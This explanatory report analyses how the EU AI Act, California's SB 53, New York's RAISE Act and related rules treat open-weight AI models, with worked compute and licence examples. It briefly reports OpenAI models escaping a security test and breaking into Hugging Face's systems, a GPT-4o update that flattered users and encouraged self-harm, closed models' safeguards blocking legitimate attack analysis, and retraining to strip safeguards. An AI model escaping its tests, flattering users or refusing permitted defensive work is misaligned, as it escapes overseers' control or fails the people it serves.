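# How AI laws and export rules treat open-weight models

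## What open weights are and how a law can miss them

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download them. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells or grants access to the model. The European Union, the United States and China have all written laws or export rules for advanced AI since 2023, and these rules often affect open and closed models differently. Some explicitly exempt open models from a duty. Others make no exception, but their definitions of the companies covered leave out most open developers. A few apply to open developers directly.

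### Weights and training compute

A language model turns the input text into numbers, combines them with its weights by multiplication and addition through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next token, a short piece of text. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Training adjusts the weights slightly, over and over, across trillions of tokens, until the predictions become good.

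Training a model produces a file of weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. That fits on a portable hard drive. Running the model takes a rack of specialised chips, so only people who can buy or rent that hardware can run it, but copying the file costs almost nothing compared with making it. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

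Several laws use training compute to pick out the models they cover. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common estimate for the main training run is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per weight when the model reads a token and four more when the training program works out how to adjust that weight.

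Olmicro is a family of small models that the American research institute Ai2 released on 30 November 2026. The largest has 2.7 billion weights and, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, was trained on 5.27 trillion tokens. These figures imply about 8.5 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, or a week of computing on 128 chips. A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cover the model only if its training had used more than a thousand times as much compute.

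The total number of weights can be a misleading guide to training compute. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to K3, also has 2.8 trillion weights, but only about 104 billion are active at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The formula uses the active number, so a model of that design would cross 10²⁶ FLOP only after training on about 160 trillion tokens. The formula also leaves out the further training that developers do after the main run, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the new model's gains to a large increase in that training. A regulator who downloads the file can count the weights but can't tell how many tokens the model was trained on, and so depends largely on the developer for the figure that decides whether the law applies.

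### Closed, open-weight and open-source

Claude Opus 5.5, from the American company Anthropic, is a current closed model. Customers send it requests over the internet but never get a copy of the model. They pay by the token, at twice the rate Moonshot charges for K3.1 Pro, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026).

Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying users on 23 October 2026. About twelve days later, it made the model open-weight by putting the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Moonshot still sells access to the model. A company can therefore publish a model's weights and also run the same model as a service, and a rule may treat those two activities differently.

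"Open source" has a stricter meaning than "open weight", though people often use it for such models. In software it means that users may use, study, modify and share the work, and the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* applies the same four freedoms to AI. Kimi K3 has public weights but falls short of this standard because its licence restricts some commercial use. A business that sells access to models and has, with its affiliates, more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Willison noted with approval that Moonshot calls the model "open weight" and never "open source".

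Without the training data and code, an outsider can run and alter a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Olmicro is a current example of full disclosure, as Ai2 released the weights, the training data and code, the evaluation results and 1,707 snapshots taken during training. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), found that half of the ten most-used open models carry an OSI-approved licence, but noted that this does not mean they meet the OSI's definition of open-source AI. Legislators have written their own tests, so whether a model counts as open source depends on the law.

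### What publication changes for a regulator

Nobody can recall published weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could have stopped distributing the model, but existing copies would have kept working.

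Hugging Face or a similar host can delete its copy of a model, and Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier to casual misuse. But someone determined will find the model on another site or on a colleague's disk. Open models are also harder to fix, because the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make people switch to it, whereas the developer of a closed model can install a fix for every user at once.

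An order to withdraw or correct a closed model can work at any time, but with an open model the order has to come before publication. After that, regulators can act only through the companies that host the file, run it for customers or supply the chips. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

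The developer of an open-weight model also cannot see what people do with copies they run on private hardware. The seller of a closed model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and cut off those who break its terms. An open developer can do this only for a service it runs itself, so it mostly cannot meet a legal duty to monitor use. Licence terms are a weak substitute for these controls. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbids. Responsibility is also harder to assign, because several developers in several countries may each change an open model before it does any harm.

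Anyone who has the weights can remove the developer's safeguards by retraining the model or switching off the filters around it.

Lawmakers still have reasons to regulate open models lightly. Outside researchers can examine them, developers with little money can adapt them to a minority language or a specialised job, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Bengio and colleagues say open models might need special requirements, such as stricter testing before release, or special exemptions, for instance from reporting duties.

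### Four ways to leave open models out

The most direct way is an express exemption, which frees open models or their developers from a duty that others have. A hypothetical clause might read, "Developers shall submit every new model for testing before release, except models whose weights are free to download." The White House reportedly chose such an exemption in August 2026 for its voluntary review of advanced models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*; Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). Which models qualify then depends on how the clause defines "open". Kimi K3 would qualify if the definition required only downloadable weights, but might not if it also required a free licence.

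Open models can also fall outside a rule that never mentions them if it has a threshold for compute, revenue or size. For example, a law might apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $1 billion. Publishing weights tends to hold a developer's revenue down, since other companies can then sell access to the same model. On the day Willison wrote about the release of Kimi K3's weights, seven providers were already offering the model through a single marketplace, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Across the market, open models account for 20% of usage, measured in tokens, but 4% of revenue, according to a Mozilla report cited by the Open Source Initiative. However, a revenue threshold also exempts small closed developers, and it may cover a large company such as Meta or Alibaba that publishes weights alongside its main business.

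A law can also miss open weights if publishing them does not trigger its requirements. Suppose a law requires any company offering a chatbot to the public to register it first. A developer that only uploads weights has not offered a chatbot, so it does not have to register, but a firm that downloads the weights and offers the public a chatbot built on them does. The duty then falls on the firm, which may know very little about how the model was made, rather than on the developer that made it. Moonshot, for example, would have to register its own Kimi app, but uploading the weights to Hugging Face would not require registration.

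A law can also miss open weights because of its territorial reach. If an act binds only developers established in Country A, a developer in Country B can publish its weights without regard to the act, and people in Country A can download them. The act wouldn't cover a closed developer in Country B either, but Country A could at least order its networks to block that developer's service. Blocking wouldn't affect copies of open weights already on computers inside the country.

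Under an express exemption or a service trigger, publishing its weights takes a developer outside the rule. A closed laboratory could in principle escape in the same way, by publishing its weights or giving up its service. Thresholds and territorial limits depend on who the developer is. Publishing does not directly change whether they apply, so open developers escape only while they remain small enough or foreign. An open developer that grows can cross a revenue threshold without any change in the law, whereas an express exemption protects it until someone repeals or narrows the clause.

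### Brakes and substitution

How much an omission matters depends on what the rule does. A developer that doesn't have to file a yearly report saves some staff time. An omission matters more in a brake, meaning any rule or order that slows or stops the development or release of advanced models, such as a cap on training compute, a waiting period for tests, or an order to shut a model off. A reporting duty is hardly a brake unless compliance holds up a release. But a legislature that later wanted a brake might well start from the definitions already in its laws and carry over their omissions.

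If a law restrains only some AI developers, others may supply the capability that the restrained developers would have supplied. Even without such a law, Özcan and colleagues observed, one company can publish what another considers too dangerous to release openly. If a law restrained only closed laboratories, companies would differ in their legal obligations as well as in their judgement of the danger.

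*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, their safeguards interfered with the work because it involved real attack commands and the providers could not tell a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own hardware. The company worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that it said would usually take days.

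The obstacle was the closed providers' own caution, not a law. The case shows how quickly a capable user can switch when an adequate open model already exists. It is much weaker evidence about a long brake on closed models, under which open developers would have to keep making better models while the closed laboratories did not. Part of the uncertainty is distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. If open developers rely on it heavily, the brake would slow them too, because they would have no newer closed models to train on; otherwise, they could continue alone.

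For any measure that slows closed laboratories, we therefore need to know who would still be free to advance and whether they would be able to. The first question is legal, and the answer depends on whom each rule binds, what test it applies, and what changes when the weights are published.

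## The EU AI Act's open-source exemptions

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has several exemptions for open-source AI. They mostly spare developers paperwork, but developers of the most capable models must follow the full rules whether or not they publish the weights. The Act regulates AI models and AI systems separately. A model such as Kimi K3 is a component with many possible uses, while a system is a product that contains a model, such as a chatbot or a program that screens job applications.

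### Open-source systems

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless they are prohibited, high-risk (those used in hiring, for example) or covered by the transparency rules of Article 50, which require a chatbot to make clear to people that they are talking to a machine. The law firm Orrick's guide *The EU AI Act* (2024) describes the exception as surprisingly limited. The Act requires very little of other systems, so the exemption mainly benefits products that would have had almost no duties anyway. For example, an open-source spam filter is exempt, but a proprietary one has almost no duties either. An open-source program for ranking job applicants has to meet the same high-risk rules as a proprietary one.

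A July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Since 2 December 2026, the amendment has also prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

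Open-source systems must comply with the new ban, and recital 12 of the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains how far their developers' responsibility goes. A developer may not release a system intended to make such material, or one that foreseeably and repeatably makes it and lacks adequate safeguards. The safeguards must withstand foreseeable workarounds that require no significant technical modification, such as a cleverly worded prompt. Retraining the weights to remove refusals looks like a significant modification, so an open-source developer would probably not have to make that impossible. If people get around the safeguards anyway, the developer must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it released the system, and the recital mentions open-source release as an example.

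Article 25(4) has a smaller exemption. A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's maker the information and technical access it needs. People who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model, so the exemption does not help developers of open language models.

### What open-source models are exempt from

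The Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models covers language models, and the European Commission enforces it through its AI Office. The European Commission (2025) explained how it interprets the chapter in guidelines issued in July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

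As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The largest Olmicro model, at about 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, is just below that threshold, but a model below it can still count as general-purpose if it competently performs a wide range of tasks.

The duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Uploading the weights to a public repository counts as placing the model on the market when people in the EU can download them, even if the download is free or the developer is outside the EU. The site hosting the file does not become the provider. The AI Act therefore covers developers who only upload a file, while a law about public AI services might not.

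Article 53(1) gives every provider four duties:

- keep technical documentation about the model, its training and its test results, ready for the authorities;
- give companies that build the model into their products the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it before releasing the model.

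Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt providers of qualifying open-source models from preparing technical documentation, giving information to other companies and appointing a representative. Providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. The summary must follow the European Commission's template, and the Commission confirms in a separate Q&A that this applies to open-source models too.

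The Commission reasons that a developer who publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage has already been transparent. Publishing these reveals little about the training data or how the developer handled copyright, so the two duties that concern data still apply.

This reasoning is less convincing for the technical documentation. The file for the authorities covers the architecture, but also computing resources, energy consumption and testing, which can't be determined from the weights. Training compute matters most because it largely decides whether the exemption applies. The Commission can still demand this figure from an exempt developer, but a developer outside the EU may have no representative there for the Commission to deal with.

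### The licence, the published information and the money

A model with downloadable weights does not automatically qualify. Its licence must let people freely access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and if any one of these rights is missing the exemption is lost. The European Commission gives examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to research or non-commercial use;
- a ban on passing the model on;
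- an extra licence once the number of users exceeds a threshold;
- a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

Kimi K3's licence very likely fails this test because it requires larger businesses to enter a separate agreement, which is close to both of the last two examples.

The licence may require users to credit the developer and to share modified versions on the same terms. The guidelines are less clear about how far it may forbid dangerous uses. One passage allows no restrictions on use beyond these two terms, but a later one permits narrow safety restrictions if they are proportionate and do not unfairly single out groups of users. A clause against making biological weapons would presumably be allowed. Meta's ban on military use is a harder case because it excludes a whole class of users, whatever their purpose. For safety reasons, developers may also verify who is downloading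 a model, but they may not discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin.

The developer has to publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage, including the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what someone needs to build it into a product. The developer can keep the training code and the training data itself secret. Ai2 went well beyond what the Act requires for the exemption by publishing both for Olmicro.

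Charging for the model also ends the exemption, and the Commission interprets charging broadly. It includes offering the model free to academics while companies pay, offering it free only up to a certain scale of use, and requiring people to buy support or training before they can get it. It also includes offering the model only on the developer's own website, behind a payment or alongside advertisements. The Commission also counts demanding personal data in return for access, unless the developer uses the data strictly for the model's security. A developer whose download page has a registration form that collects personal data may therefore lose the exemption.

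The developer can sell optional extras, such as support, plug-ins or a premium version with more features, as long as the model itself stays free to obtain and use. Transactions between microenterprises do not count as monetisation.

Moonshot could therefore run a paid service for K3 without losing the exemption, and its problem is the clause about large companies. The exemption could not have applied to Kimi K3.1 Pro before Moonshot published the weights, even if the licence that followed was completely free, because until then the model was available only from Moonshot and only for money.

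### Models with systemic risk

The exemptions don't apply to models with what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning that they could significantly affect the EU market through their reach or through harm to areas such as public health, safety, security or fundamental rights. A model is classed this way if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do once cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the 10²⁶ FLOP used in American state laws. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. This could matter for distillation, which may give a model the abilities of a larger one with much less compute.

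A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. A developer planning a large training run may therefore have to notify before the run ends. In the notification, it can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. This argument has some chance in late 2026, because the comparison is with the most advanced models, and a model just over the threshold may be far behind them. But the systemic-risk duties apply while the Commission considers the argument, and the Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to drop the classification. Excluding safeguards is especially sensible for open models, because users can remove them.

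Article 55 then requires the provider to:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

The exemption does not cover open models that pose systemic risk, so the requirements for technical documentation, information for other companies and a representative apply to them. Transparency does not stop a capable model from helping someone attack a hospital's computers, so the case for the exemption, that open developers are already transparent, does not address this kind of risk.

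The threshold probably catches the leading open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 104 billion active weights, so by the usual formula it would cross 10²⁵ FLOP after training on

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 16 trillion tokens.

That is only about three times what Ai2 used for a model with 2.7 billion weights, so it would be surprising if Moonshot had used less. Training after the main run also counts towards the total. If Moonshot did use at least that much, K3.1 Pro is a model with systemic risk and the wording of its licence doesn't matter.

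The presumption of systemic risk depends on training compute. A model with 70 billion weights would reach the threshold only after training on about 24 trillion tokens. Some accounts wrongly use model size as a simpler test. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, tells Chinese developers that advanced models with 70 billion weights or more carry the full systemic-risk duties.

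### Security for weights that anyone can download

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, sets out ways to comply with the Act. Under Commitment 6 of its safety and security chapter, signatories protect a model from theft until they publish its weights or securely delete them. A duty to prevent theft makes little sense after the developer has given the model away, but a signatory that plans to publish a model's weights still needs strong security during training and testing, when a thief could take a model that might prove too dangerous to publish.

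The same commitment also exempts any model less capable than one people can already download, presumably because a thief would gain nothing by stealing it. A strong open release can therefore relax the rules for closed laboratories, since the Code no longer requires this protection for closed models weaker than the new one.

The Code also calls for signatories to choose safeguards that suit how they release a model and that withstand attacks such as retraining. This is much harder for open models. A filter on a company's servers can protect a closed model, but the developer of an open model has to rely on measures built into the weights, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data. If those measures leave an unacceptable risk, the remaining option is not to publish the weights.

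Incident reporting is another awkward fit, since an open developer may learn of a serious incident only from the victim or the news.

Signing the Code is optional. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Several of them publish weights, including OpenAI (gpt-oss-120b) and the French company Mistral. Meta refused to sign, according to the trade news site PPC Land. A company that refuses must still meet the duties and show the AI Office how its own measures do so, for instance by comparing them with the Code. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. For signatories, the Commission mostly checks whether they follow the Code, and it may take their compliance into account when setting a fine.

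### Responsibility for modified models

People download open weights partly in order to change them, and someone who changes a model enough becomes the provider of the new version. The European Commission's test is whether the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator it uses compute. The modifier becomes a provider when

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original.

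If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it does not.

The fallback limit can be far stricter than the real one. For an original model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the real limit is about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, fifty times the fallback. An exempt open-source developer has no duty to document its training compute for the companies that use its model. The exemption can therefore make it easier for a developer who modifies the model to become a provider by accident. Modifiers can often avoid this by estimating the compute from the number of weights and training tokens, if the original developer has published both.

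A modifier who crosses the limit on a model without systemic risk has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55.

The Commission accepts that few modifications are currently this large. Retraining a model to remove its refusals takes a tiny fraction of the original compute, so someone who does it does not become a provider under the one-third test. They might still meet the broader test of a significant change in systemic risk, but the guidelines give no other figure for judging that. The Commission justifies the limit partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee what very large modifications will do. By the same logic, the original provider should foresee small, obvious modifications, including the removal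 of safeguards, and allow for them before release.

### One developer, three cases

Suppose a Canadian company trains a language model with 70 billion weights on 12 trillion tokens, using about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It publishes the weights, the architecture and the usage information under a licence that lets anyone do anything with the model as long as they credit the company. It then trains a larger version, with 200 billion weights and 25 trillion tokens, using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and publishes it on the same terms. In a third case, the company instead releases the smaller model under a licence that is free for researchers but that businesses must pay for.

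| Duty | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, free licence | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, free licence | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, businesses pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies using the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notification and Article 55 duties | No | Yes | No |

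If the company charges businesses, it loses its exemption from three duties, all of which it could meet by preparing some documents and signing a contract with a representative. Using six times the compute has much larger consequences, because the company must then tell the Commission about the model, test it for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and keep the weights secure until release. These duties could delay or stop the release, even though the licence is free.

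If a Polish firm then retrained the smaller model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it would exceed the one-third limit of 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and become the provider of its own version. If it used only 10²⁴ FLOP, it would normally remain a user of the Canadian model.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. The July amendment did not delay that date. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, order providers to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the EU market before August 2025, including open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

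The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It wrote to those that had not published a training summary or had ignored informal questions, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name the recipients, so outsiders can't tell from the requests which open models the Commission treats as having systemic risk and have to rely on estimates of compute.

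The training summary is the easiest duty to check from outside, because it must be public and open-source developers are not exempt. When enforcement began, researchers at Trinity College Dublin had assessed 39 summaries and found another 20 missing, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. They found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. They listed DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent among the Chinese companies that had recently released models.

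Chinese developers also did not sign a separate voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations had signed by early August, according to Huxiu. The only Chinese signatory Huxiu named was the computer maker Lenovo. Meta signed this code, although it had rejected the general-purpose Code.

Weak compliance has not kept Chinese models out of Europe. Siemens has built Alibaba's Qwen models into its software for managing products, Huxiu reported. Alibaba would normally be responsible for the model and Siemens for the system. The EU itself is testing Chinese open-weight models as part of its work on AI and cybersecurity, according to *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* (Chang, 2026).

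Developers can also deal with EU law by excluding Europeans from their licences. Meta did this for the image-reading models in its Llama 3.2 (September 2024) and Llama 4 (April 2025) families. Its usage policies gave no rights to individuals domiciled in the EU or to companies with their main place of business there. Tencent's licence for Hunyuan-Large, from November 2024, excluded the EU altogether. All three releases came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, and Meta's main concern at the time was reportedly data-protection law, so these exclusions are weak evidence of the Act's effect on open developers.

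Under the Act, a developer can exclude the EU in its licence, but the exclusion must be clear and unequivocal and must cover the use of its model in products for the EU market. If another company brings the model in anyway as part of a product, that company becomes the provider. It could then face all the Article 55 duties for a model it did not train, and possibly a claim for breaking the licence. Tencent's blanket exclusion seems to meet this test. Meta's probably doesn't, because its policies still let Europeans use products that contained the models. A developer that excludes the EU also gives up the open-source exemption, but it doesn't need it if its model is not on the EU market.

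The Commission has so far focused mainly on closed laboratories. In September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The newsletter also covers an open letter from three civil-society groups and their supporters, who want the EU to check what providers declare about their compute and test results. For an open model trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP, such a check could determine whether the developer has to do much more than publish a training summary.

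A recall would achieve much less against an open model than against a closed one, even leaving aside copies already downloaded. The Commission could order Moonshot to take down its own files and stop serving K3.1 Pro to European customers. But these powers apply only to providers, and under the guidelines a site that merely hosts the weights is not a provider.

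## US state laws on frontier developers

In the United States, the main laws on advanced AI are state laws. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models. Neither California's law nor New York's exempts open-weight models, but the main duties don't apply to many open developers because they use too little training compute or have too little revenue.

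### California's vetoed bill

California's legislature passed an earlier, stricter bill, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047), in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP if the computing would cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It had no revenue test, so a start-up that raised enough from investors to train such a model would have faced the full duties before it earned anything.

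Before it began training, the developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and any modified copies, but only where the developer controlled them. The developer of an open-weight model therefore had to be able to stop its own training runs and servers, but not copies on other people's computers.

Companies that rent out large computing clusters also had to be able to shut down the machines on which a customer trained or ran models, if that customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. This could have affected a downloaded open model, but only if someone ran it on a very large rented cluster.

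The rules on modified copies were more of a problem for open developers. The bill defined "derivatives" to include exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned (trained further on new data) with up to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Fine-tuning that exceeded that amount and cost more than $10 million created a new covered model, and whoever made it became its developer. Read literally, the bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would have left out the cheap retraining that removes safeguards. This was probably a drafting mistake, since the bill elsewhere required developers to assess the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

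The original developer had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. Unlike the shutdown duty, these duties also covered copies outside the developer's control.

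Open developers objected that they would be held responsible for changes they could neither see nor prevent. Open licences usually disclaim liability, but the bill voided any contract term that waived or shifted liability for a violation, so these licences would not have protected them. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes a wider complaint that policy proposals often assume one company makes a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards.

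The bill's defenders could reasonably argue that it would not burden small developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called its requirements "not onerous", partly because they applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. A hobbyist who fine-tuned one of those models would have had no duties as its developer. The bill also required developers to take reasonable care rather than guarantee safety, and a court would have compared a developer's precautions with those of its peers.

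The objection still applies to a company like Meta that might want to publish a very large model. The bill might well have stopped it from publishing the weights if the model could help someone cause mass casualties and the company could not find safeguards that survive retraining. Supporters could reasonably see that as the purpose of the bill. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, or $10 million for a model whose compute cost $100 million. For later violations, it could have sought up to 30%.

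Newsom gave a different reason for his veto. He argued in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. The law he signed a year later kept the compute threshold and added a revenue test, which further narrowed the group of developers with full duties.

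### The laws that passed

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, and the legislature tried to follow their advice in SB 53. He signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law requires developers to disclose how they manage risk but doesn't prescribe how safe a model must be.

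California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

New York uses the same two tests. Its governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, which contains the rewritten text, copies much of SB 53 word for word.

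| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Large frontier developer | Also over $500 million in revenue | Also over $500 million in revenue |
| Duties of every frontier developer | Short transparency report at release; incident reports within 15 days | Short transparency report at release; incident reports within 72 hours |
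| Extra duties of large ones | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments | The same, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can face that penalty | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The safety framework is a public document describing how the developer tests for and reduces catastrophic risk and how it decides whether to release a model. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful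 human oversight, or the model evading control.

New York's disclosure statement is the closest thing to a licence in either law. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file that names its owners and contacts. The penalty for a missing statement is $1,000 a day. The regulator does not assess the model before accepting the statement, so the requirement is a form of registration and does little to restrain developers.

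Illinois followed with SB 315, which resembles these laws but adds an audit requirement. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, but it was still in force in late 2026, and New York had opened registration for January. The federal government prefers a lighter approach. At the end of September, heads of AI companies met President Trump to endorse a plan that favours self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

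### Who is left out

SB 53 and the RAISE Act still apply to a frontier developer that publishes its model's weights. Both define deploying a model as making it available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, which fits an open release at least as well as a paid service. The developer must therefore publish a transparency report by the time the weights go online, just as a closed developer must when it opens its service.

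The revenue test matters much more to open developers. Suppose an American start-up raises $2 billion from investors, trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and publishes the weights. It earns $60 million a year from its own hosted version. Investment doesn't count as revenue, so the start-up is a frontier developer but not a large one.

A frontier developer that does not count as large would have to publish the short transparency report, which covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. It would also have to report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, in California, protect whistleblowers. It would not need a safety framework or have to tell anyone whether it had checked if the model could help someone make a biological weapon. If it skipped the short report, neither state's attorney general could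 seek the civil penalties in the table, which apply only to large frontier developers.

A closed start-up with the same figures would get the same treatment, but it would probably pass the $500 million threshold sooner, because no other company could sell its model without permission. If it passed the threshold in 2027, it would have the full duties from January 2028.

Earlier drafts of both laws would have covered more of these companies. SB 53's revenue threshold was $100 million until shortly before the final vote, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the first RAISE text defined large developers by compute and the rewrite used revenue instead. A compute test can cover a well-funded open start-up that spends a great deal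 while earning little, which a revenue test would miss.

The omission was at least partly deliberate. The California Legislature said in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it conceded that their models might pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and that new legislation might then be needed. However, a start-up that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP may not be behind the frontier, and the revenue test still excludes it.

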